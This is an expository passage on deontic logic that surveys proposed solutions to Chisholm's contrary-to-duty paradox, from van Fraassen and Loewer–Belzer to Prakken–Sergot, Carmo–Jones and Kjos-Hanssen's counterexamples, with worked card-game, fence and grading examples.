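Conditional probabilities raise the same difficulty. Most people with a cough recover within a week, but we cannot conclude that a particular patient with a cough will probably do so, because she may also have tuberculosis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap left the probability calculus unchanged and added the rule that, when applying it, we should use the probability given the total evidence. Van Fraassen proposed the same approach for obligation. Let A sum up exactly what we know will be the case whatever we do. If O(B/A) is true, we ought to follow, or at least try to follow, a course of action that leads to an outcome in which B is true.

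A fact is fixed only if it holds "whatever we do", so Jones's staying at home is not fixed while he can still catch a train, however firmly he has decided on it. He has to leave ¬H out when he applies the rule, and by that rule he ought to go and to tell his neighbours. Once the last train has left, ¬H is fixed, and by O(¬T/¬H) he ought not to tell them. Likewise, John has to use what is obligatory given both the first wrong and the shooting. The rule never requires anyone to do two incompatible things, because O(B/A) and O(¬B/A) cannot both be true. It does require a person's relevant knowledge to fit into a single statement, and van Fraassen advised anyone whose knowledge doesn't fit to switch to a richer language.

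Van Fraassen therefore distinguished practical judgments from theoretical ones. "Don't tell them" is a practical judgment, which answers what to do. It rests on the theoretical judgment that Jones ought not to tell them given the known conditions. Van Fraassen's logic can express only theoretical judgments, each qualified by "other things being equal". He read "Thou shalt not kill", taken as an unconditional obligation, as meaning that it is morally better not to kill than to kill, other things being equal. Killing can therefore still be justified under special conditions.

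Loewer and Belzer objected that Lewis's version of the ordering account never yields an unconditional duty to act, and the objection applies equally to van Fraassen's. In these systems O(A) describes the best outcomes, and the actual world may be too far from them for O(A) to guide action. O(A/B) does not express an actual duty either, even when B is true, because some further fact may cancel it. Loewer and Belzer concluded that Lewis had formalised only prima facie obligations, which hold unless something overrides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what the point of these conditionals is if we can never detach anything from them.

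Van Fraassen's partial answer is that all the practical judgments a person makes at one moment rest on the same statement A, and that obligations under a single condition obey the laws of system D. If Jones ought to keep quiet and ought to stay off the road, he can infer by the logic of O(·/A) that he ought to do both. But the language has no way to state that A includes everything that is fixed, or to compare what someone ought to do now with what he ought to have done an hour ago. Those who wanted a logic of actual duties had to add something to it, and they disagreed about what to add.

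### A stronger conditional

Mott (1973), in *On Chisholm's Paradox*, kept the one-place O and replaced the material conditional. He first gave O a more practical meaning by considering the worlds that could come next, whereas van Fraassen had ranked possible outcomes. On Mott's reading, O(A) is true when A holds in the best of the next worlds that we can actually reach. Without the restriction to reachable worlds, any duty that required a sacrifice would disappear. For example, in the best logically possible next world, manna might rain on the starving, and Jones would not have to put a pound in the Oxfam box.

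Mott then looked for a conditional to combine with this O. In his version of the puzzle, Jones ought to be punished if he robs Smith and ought not to be punished if he doesn't. Mott tried a necessary conditional, which makes it impossible for Jones to deserve punishment without robbing Smith. But Jones might deserve punishment for murdering Smith instead. So Mott settled on Lewis's counterfactual conditional, A□→B, which is true when B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. Chisholm's two conditional duties become H□→O(T) and ¬H□→O(¬T).

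This makes factual detachment valid. If Jones does not go, the world most like ours in which he does not go is our own, so O(¬T) is true here. Deontic detachment fails because O(H) is about the best worlds we can reach from here, whereas H□→O(T) is about the best worlds we could reach if he went, and these may differ. Mott showed that if the best worlds had to be the same from every world, the paradox would return.

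Azizah al-Hibri's 1978 system also allows factual detachment but not deontic detachment, though it keeps a two-place operator. Loewer and Belzer suggest reading her O(A/B) as "if B were the case, A would actually be obligatory". On that reading, the case of John and Suzy Mae is not a counterexample. The first wrong is a fact and John has no duty to marry, so it is false that he ought to marry given the first wrong. But this reading has a serious drawback. When the condition is true, we can assert the conditional obligation only if no other fact cancels the duty, so rules such as "if you borrow money, repay it" will often be false.

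Unrestricted factual detachment also gives the wrong result when the condition is true but still avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives the example of a man who is going to kill his mother. If he kills her, he ought to do it gently. It would be absurd to conclude that he now ought to kill her gently, because he can still refrain from killing her.

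Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, found a related fault in plain counterfactual translations. In the world most like ours in which Jones does not help, only his choice is different, and his promise to help still stands. In the best alternatives to that world, he helps and tells his neighbours. It is therefore false in that world that he ought not to tell them, which makes the translation, ¬H□→O(¬T), false. The translation gives the right answer only if it is already too late for him to help.

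### Waiting until the condition is settled

Patricia Greenspan, who named the two kinds of detachment, made this timing the basis of her theory in 1975. DeCew explains Greenspan's argument with the example of a parking ticket. Suppose I am going to get a ticket next month, and if I get one I ought to pay the fine. It does not follow that I ought to pay a fine now, or even arrange to pay one. My present duty may be to avoid the ticket. The duty to pay begins when it is too late to avoid the ticket and ends when it is too late to pay.

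Greenspan's rule of factual detachment therefore requires the condition to be both true and unalterable for the agent at the time. She added that nothing is obligatory once the agent can no longer affect whether it happens. But she kept the old formula O(A⊃B) for conditional obligation. While I can still avoid the ticket and ought to, O(A⊃B) is true for any B, which is Prior's paradox again. Once I can no longer avoid the ticket, avoiding it is no longer obligatory, so the formula is no longer true for that reason. Her restriction thus keeps absurd duties from detaching, but it does not make the formula a good translation of the original rule. DeCew similarly concluded that dating obligations solves only some of the problems.

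Dating obligations also explains how people can do wrong by making their duties impossible to fulfill. In an example from *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (Goldman 1976), a teacher has promised to give her class a list on Wednesday but arrives without one. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty on Wednesday to hand it over. But on Tuesday night she could still have prepared it, so it was true on Tuesday that she ought to give the class the list on Wednesday. She did wrong by not preparing it then.

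Loewer and Belzer combined this use of time with Lewis's ranking in a system called 3-D. The system ranks histories, which are complete courses of events, rather than outcomes. A history is open at a time if it matches what has actually happened up to then, and a fact is settled if it holds in every open history. Something is actually obligatory at a time if it holds in all the best of the open histories. Duties change as events rule out better histories, but the ranking stays the same.

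In their version of Chisholm's case, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her sick grandmother. If she buys the ticket, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call.

| Time | What is settled | Best histories still open | Arabella's actual duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Nothing relevant | Her grandmother stays well, and Arabella either buys a ticket and calls or does neither | None to buy or to call |
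| t1 | Her grandmother is ill | Arabella buys a ticket and calls | To buy, and to call later |
| t2 | Her grandmother is ill and Arabella has no ticket | Arabella does not call | Not to call |

At t1 the illness is settled, so by factual detachment she has a duty to buy the ticket. By deontic detachment she then has a duty to call. By t2 she has not bought the ticket and no longer can, so by factual detachment she has a duty not to call. Both rules are valid, and they don't lead to a contradiction because the two duties about calling hold at different times.

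A settled condition is not enough for detachment, because other settled facts may cancel the duty, as the shooting cancels John's. We could include every settled fact in the condition, much as van Fraassen's rule includes every known one, but nobody knows them all. Loewer and Belzer therefore require the condition to be "ethically sufficient". A condition is ethically sufficient if, once it is settled and while the act is still possible, no further fact affects whether the act is obligatory or forbidden. Such a condition can leave out whether George Washington chopped down a cherry tree, which makes no difference to what Arabella should do. Her grandmother's illness is ethically sufficient for the duty to buy a ticket but not for the duty to call, which depends on whether she has bought one.

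The *Riggs* case illustrates the requirement. A court had to decide whether a man could inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The will was valid, and a valid will is a reason for the heir to receive the money, but that reason was not ethically sufficient. The court decided that no one should profit from his own wrong.

A claim of ethical sufficiency is itself a value judgment, so detachment in 3-D never rests on facts and conditional duties alone. Loewer and Belzer use this against John Searle's attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Even if the meaning of "promise" implies that someone who promises to visit ought to visit, Arabella's promise does not by itself imply that she actually ought to go. We must add that nothing else bears on the matter, which is itself a value judgment. Vorobej (1986), in *Conditional Obligation and Detachment*, reached the same general conclusion.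 Smoking is dangerous to John's health, and given that it is, he ought to stop. Vorobej denied that these two premises alone give John an unconditional duty to stop, and proposed a rule with a normative premise as well as a factual one.

Detachment does not seem to need the limit assumption, which says that the worlds meeting any satisfiable condition include a best one. Loewer and Belzer argue that it does, because without the assumption there might be no best open histories. But van Fraassen's value rule works without it. We can count an act as obligatory at a time if some open history with the act is better than every open history without it. When there is a best open history, this gives the same result as Loewer and Belzer's definition.

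Later systems use the same elements. *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox* (Rönnedal, 2018) combines operators for time and necessity with a two-place obligation operator based on a preference between worlds. But assigning times to obligations does not separate a duty from its breach when the two are simultaneous, as in the example of the neighbourhood with dogs and warning signs.

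### One puzzle or several?

Saint Croix and Thomason think that Chisholm's paradox has gone unsolved for half a century because it combines several problems. To separate these problems, they begin with a version that has no conditionals. Jones ought to assist his neighbours but will not, so he ought to tell them that he will not. By aggregation, the rule that joins two obligations into one, he ought both to assist them and to tell them that he will not, which is clearly false. Because this argument contains no conditional, a better analysis of conditionals cannot solve it.

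They test their answer on a card game, because intuitions about money are clearer than intuitions about morals. Two cards are on the table, a queen on the left and a two on the right. Jones picks a card in each of two rounds.

| First pick | Second pick | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Queen | $500 |
| Queen | Two | $0 |
| Two | Queen | $250 |
| Two | Two | $350 |

Before the first round, Jones ought to pick the queen. If he picks the two instead, he ought to pick the two again in the second round, because that pays $350 and picking the queen would pay only $250. Nobody would say that he ought to pick the queen first and the two second, which pays nothing. We cannot join the two obligations into one because the first concerns all four possible outcomes, while the second concerns only the outcomes that remain after he has picked the two.

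Saint Croix and Thomason evaluate each "ought" against a set of open outcomes that the context supplies. Their definition is in effect van Fraassen's value rule, with the set taking the place of the condition. They add a conditional whose "if" clause removes outcomes from the set before we evaluate the "ought" in its main clause. Factual detachment is then invalid, because in a fixed context the premises can be true and the conclusion false. But it is "pragmatically valid", because when someone asserts that Jones will not go, listeners drop the outcomes in which he goes, and the conclusion is true relative to the remaining set. This is close to van Fraassen's view that detachment belongs to the application of the logic, but it also explains why the inference seems to be part of the logic itself.

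Saint Croix and Thomason's third problem concerns standing rules. I ought to pay the carpet cleaner's bill if I have received it, but not if the carpet is still dirty. They compare the first rule to generic statements such as "I jog home from work", which remains true on a day when the speaker takes the bus. We may infer a particular duty from a generic rule unless we have a reason not to. Van Fraassen had already compared unconditional obligations to Aristotle's universal statements, which allow exceptions. The comparison with generics is suggestive, but Saint Croix and Thomason admit that linguists have no agreed account of what makes a generic statement true.

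A simpler game with three cards shows how van Fraassen's rule, which depends on what we know, differs from Loewer and Belzer's, which depends on what is settled. The cards are face down, only the left one is a face card, and Jones wins $50 if he finds it. Saint Croix and Thomason think it natural to say that he ought to pick the left card, although he cannot know this. Loewer and Belzer's rule gives that verdict. Under van Fraassen's rule, Jones has no duty to pick any particular card, because as far as he knows all three are equally likely to win. "Ought" can also follow a person's evidence. Suppose instead that Jones suspects queens tend to turn up on the left, and tells himself that he ought to pick that card. If it turns out to be a five, he will say that he ought to have picked another. Van Fraassen's rule is the better guide for someone choosing now, while Loewer and Belzer's fits better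 with what people say afterwards.

### Won's trilemma

In *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, Won (2021) argues that ordering accounts still misdescribe how people ordinarily reason about Jones. She says that Chisholm's four sentences fit three situations. In the first, Jones has not gone but still can, so he ought to go and to tell his neighbours. In the second, bad weather has stopped the trains, so he no longer has a duty to go. In the third, Jones is a firefighter whose job is to help, and he has missed the last train. He ought not to say he is coming, but he still has the duty to go and has failed in it. Solutions that rely on time describe the first two situations, but Won thinks only the third is a true contrary-to-duty case.

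An account of the third situation should meet three requirements:

- The primary obligation still holds although Jones has violated it, so O(H) and ¬H are true together.
- From the facts and the conditional duty we can infer a new "ought", that he ought not to tell them.
- The two "oughts" do not pull against each other or leave Jones with a hard choice.

Won argues that an ordering account can meet any two of these but not all three. If the actual world need not be among the best worlds, O(H) and ¬H are compatible, but factual detachment is invalid and the new "ought" does not follow. If the actual world is always among them, factual detachment is valid, but O(H) now implies that Jones goes, so he can never violate it. Suppose instead that O(H) and O(¬T) both hold. Then in the best worlds Jones goes without telling anyone, but on the numbers above that outcome is worth 7 and the best is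 worth 10.

She solves this by distinguishing two uses of "ought". It can state a rule, which stays in force when someone breaks it, or a judgment about the best thing to do in the circumstances. Jane may be subject to the rule that she ought to serve on a jury, yet rightly judge that she ought not to serve on this one because she was once the victim of a similar crime. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes how José Carmo and Andrew Jones likewise use separate operators for primary and actual obligation.

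Won builds the two uses into a dynamic semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what people accept. She adapts this semantics from Frank Veltman's account of words like "normally" and "presumably". What people accept at any point consists of the worlds they have not ruled out and a ranking of worlds. Chisholm's sentences then work as follows.

1. The rule that Jones ought to go ranks worlds where he goes above worlds where he does not.
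2. The rule that he ought to tell them if he goes ranks, among the worlds where he goes, those where he tells them above the others.
3. The rule that he ought not to tell them if he does not go ranks, among the worlds where he stays, those where he keeps quiet above the others.
4. The fact that he does not go rules out every world where he goes and leaves the ranking alone.

A judgment tests whether something holds in the best worlds that are left, without changing anything. After step 4, "Jones ought not to tell them" passes this test and "Jones ought to tell them" fails. "Jones ought to go" also fails as a judgment, but it still holds as a rule because the ranking has not changed. Since "Jones ought to go" is a rule and "Jones ought not to tell them" is a judgment, aggregation cannot combine them into a duty to go without telling.

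A defender of the ordering account can reply that van Fraassen's distinction between theoretical and practical judgments already accounts for this. O(H) is true at the same time as ¬H, because the actual world need not be among the best. The total-evidence rule then supports the practical judgment that Jones ought not to tell them. O(H) and O(¬T/¬H) do not combine, because they have different conditions. Won herself says that her system can be seen as a dynamic implementation of the ordering account, since it too consists of a set of open worlds and a ranking. She is right that the new "ought" does not follow in van Fraassen's formal language alone, but it does follow when the language is combined with its rule of application.

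The defender can also avoid giving "ought" two meanings. Won's solution requires two, and her paper sets aside the question of how listeners tell them apart. In *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, Silk (2014) uses an ordering account to argue that "ought" claims can detach from conditional ones, with a qualification, so long as the same standards of value apply in the premise and the conclusion. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses factual assumptions to separate the primary duty from the secondary one. Given that a manager has not reviewed the budget, the manager ought not to submit it, but the duty to review it still holds when no facts are assumed.

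Won's system and the ordering account still differ in one way. On the value rule, O(T) is true even after the last train has left, so there must be some sense in which Jones, stuck at home, ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. In Won's system he has no such duty, either as a rule or as a judgment. The card game gives the ordering account some support. Saint Croix and Thomason imagine an onlooker who sees Jones waste his first pick and remarks that he ought to be choosing the queen right now, meaning that he would be if he had played properly. A neighbour could similarly say, as a reproach rather than as advice, that Jones ought to be on the phone by now, telling them he is on his way.

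## Does the logic still record that a duty has been broken?

One of van Fraassen's doubts about his own logic concerned the formula O(B/B), which the value rule makes true for almost any B. For O(B/B) to hold, some outcome where B is true must be better than every outcome where B is both true and false. No outcomes of the second kind exist, so the formula is true as long as some outcome where B is true has any value at all. It follows, for example, that given that a man steals, he ought to steal. Van Fraassen saw that the logic makes violating an obligation obligatory on the assumption that the violation occurs.

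He replied that the formula is true when "rightly understood". Once an ideal is out of reach, doing the best we can involves not attaining it, and O(B/B) means no more than that. But he admitted that his logic leaves out many other moral judgments about such a situation. A thief who returns the money has done all that he ought to do given the theft, but he has still done wrong. Obligations conditional on the theft do not record that wrong, because they concern only the question "What ought to be done now?" Van Fraassen suggested that adding tenses might make it possible to answer "What ought to have been done?" as well.

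It would be costly to give up the formula. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, a paper of 1997, show that deontic detachment depends on it:

1. O(A/B). Assumption.
2. O(B⊃A/B). From line 1, by inheritance.
3. O(¬B/¬B). An instance of the formula, with ¬B in place of B.
4. O(B⊃A/¬B). From line 3, by inheritance.
5. O(B⊃A). From lines 2 and 4, since whatever is obligatory given B and also given ¬B is obligatory unconditionally.

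If O(B) also holds, O(A) follows from line 5 by the laws of system D. O(B/B) is also a reason to reject unrestricted factual detachment. Under that rule, O(B/B) and B would imply O(B), so whatever happened ought to happen.

### The fence

Tenses help when the breach comes before the duty it gives rise to. Prakken and Sergot's regulations for a holiday cottage are harder:

- There must be no fence.
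- If there is a fence, it must be white.

An owner with a white fence obeys the colour rule and breaks the ban on fences at the same moment, so we cannot assign the two duties to different times. We also cannot wait until the breach can no longer be changed, because by then it is usually too late to change whether the owner has complied with the colour rule. And we cannot treat the colour rule as overriding the ban, because the owner still has to pay any fine for having a fence.

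The value rule copes with this much.

| Outcome | Value | Breaks the ban? | Breaks the colour rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 10 | No | No |
| White fence | 5 | Yes | No |
| Brown fence | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Having no fence has value 10, a white fence 5, and a fence of any other color 1. So there ought to be no fence, and given a fence, it ought to be white. Both obligations hold whichever outcome is actual. If there is a fence, we can state the breach by asserting both O(no fence) and that there is a fence. O(fence/fence) is also true, but it doesn't cancel the ban, which has a different condition.

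Prakken and Sergot explain the example by distinguishing contextual obligations from ordinary conditional ones. An ordinary conditional obligation applies only in some circumstances, so when its condition is true we can infer the duty, at least if nothing overrides it. A contextual obligation concerns what ought to be from the point of view of someone who takes some fact as given. An owner choosing paint takes the fence as given. Whoever wrote the regulations foresaw that some owners would do this but did not have to accept it. The ban binds the owner however firmly he has decided to keep his fence.

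They read O(A/B) as a contextual obligation. O(B/B) is then harmless, since it means only that B is true in the best worlds where B is true, and nobody could violate it without making B both true and false. They concede that the usual criticisms are correct if someone reads O(B/B) as an ordinary conditional obligation. They would also formalize Chisholm's two conditional sentences differently. In their version with a dog and a warning sign, "if there is no dog, there must be no sign" is an ordinary conditional obligation, which takes effect as soon as there is in fact no dog, while "if there is a dog, there must be a sign" is contextual.

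They add a necessity operator, □, to state when a contextual obligation becomes unconditional. □B is true at a world when B is true in every world accessible from it. O(A/B) now concerns only the accessible worlds where B is true. If □B holds, these include every accessible world, so O(A/B) and □B together imply O(A), much as in Greenspan's rule of detachment.

But □B also implies O(B) and excludes O(¬B). If the fence could no longer be removed, the logic would lose both the ban and the record that it was broken. Dated operators restore the record of a broken promise, as van Fraassen hoped, because they can still express on Tuesday what Jones ought to have done on Monday. The fence case doesn't need them as long as the owner can still take the fence down, because the ban then remains in force while the fence stands.

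### What the ordering does not settle

Prakken and Sergot examine what they call Hansson–Lewis logics, the ordering accounts of Bengt Hansson (1969) and Lewis. The truth condition they use for these logics is in effect van Fraassen's value rule. They argue that the logics are not flawed as logics of contextual obligation but are too weak, because the logics allow for worlds in which something has gone wrong but put almost no constraint on how those worlds compare with one another.

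Suppose Jones ought to go to his neighbour's birthday party and ought to pay his taxes a week later. He misses the party. Surely he still ought to pay his taxes, but the logic does not guarantee it. Let the outcomes have the values 10 if he does both, 6 if he only goes to the party, 3 if he does neither, and 2 if he only pays his taxes. Before the party he ought to pay, because 10 is higher than 6. After he has missed it he ought not to pay, because 3 is higher than 2. This ranking is strange, but the value rule permits it. Putting dates on the obligations does not solve the problem, because a dated logic also needs a way to choose the best remaining future.

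The obvious repair fails if it lets an obligation carry over to any worse context in which someone can still fulfil it. In the context where Jones either goes to the party or pays his taxes, but not both, he can still do either one, so both duties carry over. By aggregation he ought then to do both, which is impossible in that context. The same argument defeats Prakken and Sergot's earlier proposal to restrict the rule to obligations unrelated to the context.

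Prakken and Sergot also think that some sets of rules are inconsistent even though they are consistent on the ordering account. Suppose three rules hold without exception: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a sign, and there must be no sign. On the ordering account, the best worlds contain neither dog nor sign, and the best of the worlds with a dog contain a sign. Prakken and Sergot grant that this is a coherent reading. On another natural reading, a rule for dog owners has to respect the other rules in force, so the second rule contradicts the third.

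Intuitions differ here. Prakken and Sergot have a parallel case in which one must not kill, must not offer anyone a cigarette, and must offer the victim a cigarette if one does kill. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010), in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, propose exactly these three obligations as the right way to represent such an example and do not suggest that they clash.

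Prakken and Sergot concluded from a further example that the wording of a code matters. "There must be no dog" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" seem consistent. Adding "there must be no poodle" seems to make them inconsistent, even though the ban on dogs already implies this rule. They therefore rank worlds only by the rules stated explicitly in the code. They compare worlds first by breaches of rules for wider contexts, then use rules for narrower contexts to break ties. On this ranking, Jones still owes his taxes after missing the party. The drawback is that adding a rule to the code can remove a conclusion that followed before.

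### Ideal and actual obligations

Prakken and Sergot saw no use in calling one of the fence rules "actual" and the other merely "ideal", since the owner is subject to both. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a series of logics on that distinction. They aimed to express, in a single language, which duty someone has violated and what that person ought to do now.

In their 2002 system, as Gabbay and Schlechta set it out, each world has a set of potentially accessible worlds and a subset of these that are actually accessible. The actually accessible worlds are those still open once we take certain things as settled, which may include an agent's decision. A function called ob assigns to each set of worlds, called a context, the propositions that are obligatory in it. A proposition is ideally obligatory if it is obligatory in the set of potentially accessible worlds, and actually obligatory if it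 is obligatory in the set of actually accessible ones. In both cases the set must also include a world where the proposition is false, so that the duty can be violated.

Suppose the owner could take his fence down but has decided to keep it. Some potentially accessible worlds have no fence, while all the actually accessible ones have a fence, white in some and brown in others. It is then true that ideally there ought to be no fence, that there is one, and that actually it ought to be white. The two obligations use different operators, so aggregation cannot combine them into a duty to have a white fence and no fence. Having a fence is not actually obligatory, because every actually accessible world has one. Actual obligations therefore include no counterpart to van Fraassen's thief, who ought to steal given that he steals.

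Gabbay and Schlechta question the requirement that an obligation must be possible to violate. They ask whether someone who is unable to kill his grandmother is no longer obliged not to kill her ("No laws for jail inmates?"). They drop the requirement, though they say they do so mainly for simplicity. They also suggest that a definition of violation should take the past into account. Under this definition, someone violates O(A/B) if B is now true and A is false, and the obligation was once in force when A and B could both have been true.

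Carmo and Jones thought the key to contrary-to-duty obligations was what is settled, not a ranking of worlds. They count O(A/B) as true when A is compatible with B and obligatory in every part of B where A is still possible. Gabbay and Schlechta show that this definition makes ob behave like a ranking, so their approach is closer to the ordering account than it seems. The definition also brings back a limited form of strengthening the condition. John's duty to marry Suzy Mae does not survive the shooting, because the marriage is then impossible. But Smith can still repay a loan that Jones has forgiven, so if he ought to repay it given the loan, he ought to repay it given the loan and the forgiveness.

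Much of the later dispute is about which conditions ob should satisfy. In the list below, which keeps Carmo and Jones's numbering, P and Q are propositions and X and Y are contexts.

- 5(a). Nothing impossible is obligatory: ∅ is never in ob(X).
- 5(b). Only what happens inside the context matters. If P and Q are true in the same worlds of X, then P is in ob(X) exactly when Q is.
- 5(c). If P and Q are in ob(X), so is P∩Q. A weaker version applies only if P and Q can both be true in X.
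- 5(d). If P is part of X and is in ob(X), then in any wider context it is obligatory either to be outside X or to make P true.
- 5(e). If P is in ob(X), it is also in ob(Y) for every Y within X where P is still possible.
- 5(f). If P is in ob(X) and in ob(Y), it is in ob(X∪Y).

Condition 5(e) is the rule that the party and the taxes defeated, given 5(a) and the strong version of 5(c).

### Kjos-Hanssen's results

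In 1997 Carmo and Jones conjectured that condition 5(e) could be added to conditions 5(a) to 5(d). Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen had already refuted this in a term paper at the University of Oslo, according to *"A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations" characterized*, a post on his website. Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening 5(c). But in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020), Kjos-Hanssen derived an absurdity without using 5(c). Let A be "he does not steal" and B be "he commits adultery", and suppose all four combinations of theft and adultery are possible.

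1. A is obligatory in the context of all worlds. Assumption.
2. A is obligatory given A∨¬B. From line 1, by 5(e).
3. A∨B is obligatory in the context of all worlds. From line 2, by 5(d), since being outside A∨¬B means stealing and committing adultery.
4. A∨B is obligatory given ¬A. From line 3, by 5(e), since adultery is still possible.
5. B is obligatory given ¬A. From line 4, by 5(b).

It follows that a man who steals ought to commit adultery, and the same would follow for any other unrelated proposition put in place of B. This is Prior's paradox of 1954, recurring in a logic with a two-place operator. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) gave Carmo and Jones's logic its first theorem prover, and *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) described the logic as known to be "robust against contrary-to-duty scenarios".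 That description is wrong for any version that contains 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e).

Carmo and Jones revised the system again in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a milder problem that also affects this revision, and checked his results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step. James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, from best to worst. It seems safe to assume that his grade ought to be an A given that it is an A or a B, and ought to be a C given that it is a C or a D.

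1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A or C. By 5(b), because within this context "A or C" amounts to "A".
2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be A or C. By 5(b) again, because here it amounts to "C".
3. Given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C. From lines 1 and 2, by 5(f).
4. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C. From line 3, by 5(e), because a C is still possible.
5. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C. From line 4, by 5(b).

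If James cannot get an A, he ought to get a C, even though a B is available. This is plainly the wrong advice to give a student, though the effect is more limited than in the theft example, because C must already be the better option in some context.

Kjos-Hanssen also classified every finite model of the strongest 1997 system, which consists of 5(a) to 5(e) with the strong version of 5(c), and found only three kinds. In the first, nothing is ever obligatory. In the second, the only obligatory propositions in a context are those already true throughout it. In the third, there is a single forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it. Such a system cannot express the fence rules, because the ban on fences would have to forbid both the world with a white fence and the world with a brown one. If only the brown-fence world is forbidden, a fence ought to be white, but having a fence is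 not itself wrong.

| Result | Conditions used | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| After a violation, any unrelated proposition is obligatory | 5(b), 5(d), 5(e) | The strongest 1997 system, the 2002 variant with 5(e), the 2013 system |
| C is obligatory although B is available | 5(b), 5(e), 5(f) | The 2022 system, and the strongest 1997 system, which implies 5(f) |
| At most one world is forbidden | 5(a) to 5(e), with the strong 5(c) | The strongest 1997 system |

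All three results need 5(e), so none of them touches the systems of 1997 and 2002 that have only 5(a) to 5(d).

Van Fraassen's value rule escapes them for the same reason. If the grades from A to D are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, both assumptions about James hold, and so do the first three lines of the argument. Given any grade from A to D, it ought to be A or C, because an A is worth more than a B. Line 4 fails because, once an A is excluded, the best grade that counts as "A or C" is a C, which is worth less than a B. The rule instead makes a B obligatory, as it should.

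The result does not depend on these numbers. The value rule always satisfies 5(b), because it depends only on outcomes inside the context. It also satisfies 5(f), because if P's best outcome in X beats every outcome in X without P, and the same holds in Y, then the better of those two best outcomes beats every outcome without P in either context. But 5(e) is a form of strengthening the condition, which van Fraassen rejected because of the case of John and Suzy Mae.

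In his earlier paper, Kjos-Hanssen proposed a weaker condition to replace 5(e), based on the idea that we should relax our standards only when we have to. Under this condition, if some of a context's ideal worlds remain in a narrower context, they are exactly the ideal worlds of the narrower context. The value rule satisfies the condition whenever there are best worlds. But the condition does not constrain contexts that contain none of the original ideal worlds, and a breach of duty always produces such a context. The condition gives the right result for James but still allows a ranking on which Jones, having missed a birthday party, ought not to pay his taxes.

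## Can obligations conflict, and what did van Fraassen change his logic to say?

Van Fraassen also doubted his 1972 logic because it leaves no room for conflicting duties. Suppose a man promised to visit Mary on Saturday and also promised to visit Martha, without noticing that he cannot do both. If he has a duty to keep each promise, then he ought to visit Mary, and he also ought not to, because visiting Martha means not visiting Mary. On the value rule, these two claims cannot both be true.

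When all values lie on a single scale, either one visit is worth more than the other or they are worth the same. If visiting Mary is worth more, the man ought to visit her and has no duty to visit Martha. If each visit is worth 5 and staying at home is worth 0, he ought to visit one of the women but has no duty to visit either one in particular.

Van Fraassen therefore thought it more accurate to call his system a logic of the obligations that remain after conflicts have been resolved. He did not believe that people can always resolve these conflicts. Judges settle unforeseen clashes between laws by precedent and reinterpretation, but morality has no judges, and nobody can make a new moral rule by decree or vote.

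Castañeda's proposal to add subscripts to "ought" helps only a little with conflicting obligations. The subscripts would distinguish the form of an ethical duty from that of a duty of law or etiquette, so a clash between law and etiquette would involve two different operators and no contradiction. But van Fraassen pointed out that ethical duties also divide into kinds, such as duties to Peter and duties to Paul, and that these can conflict as well. He thought subscripts were at best a first approximation.

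### Conflicting reasons or conflicting duties?

Many philosophers hold that reasons can conflict but duties cannot. For Castañeda, the ethical "ought" serves to resolve such conflicts. In 1983 Philippa Foot distinguished two uses of the word. "He ought to visit Mary" can mean that something, such as a promise, counts in favour of the visit, and two statements of this kind can support opposite actions. It can also mean that visiting Mary is morally the best thing to do, which excludes the opposite claim. In 1984 Alan Donagan argued that a rational moral system may leave someone with incompatible duties only if he has already done wrong.

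Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defines a moral dilemma as a conflict between all-things-considered obligations, those that remain after we weigh every reason.

1. O(A). He ought to visit Mary.
2. O(B). He ought to visit Martha.
3. O(A∧B). From lines 1 and 2, by aggregation, which joins two obligations into one.
4. A∧B is impossible.
5. ¬O(A∧B). From line 4, because "ought" implies "can".

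Anyone who believes in dilemmas can avoid this paradox by giving up aggregation or the principle that "ought" implies "can". Brink replies that other paradoxes rest on more secure principles. A contradiction can be derived without aggregation. Since visiting Martha excludes visiting Mary, line 2 implies O(¬A) by inheritance, and A2 does not allow O(¬A) alongside line 1. This will not persuade someone who rejects A2, but it shows that giving up aggregation is not enough.

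Brink accepts that some conflicts of reasons have no solution. He argues that in such a case the man's only all-things-considered duty is to keep one promise or the other. The value rule has the same result when two outcomes tie.

The main evidence that obligations can conflict is how people feel after such choices. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that someone who has acted for the best may still reasonably regret what he left undone, and the man who visits Mary surely owes Martha an apology. But Brink can explain the apology too, which weakens this evidence. The promise to Martha was a real reason, and letting her down calls for an apology even if he was right to do it.

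A better argument against the 1972 logic is that some hard choices are not ties. If two options tie, any small improvement to one settles the choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the German occupation. Making the journey slightly safer would not settle his choice, so the two options were not tied, yet neither was better. A single scale of values cannot represent options related in this way. The student may still have had only one duty, to do one or the other, so the example doesn't show that he had two conflicting duties.

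### Should a logic take sides?

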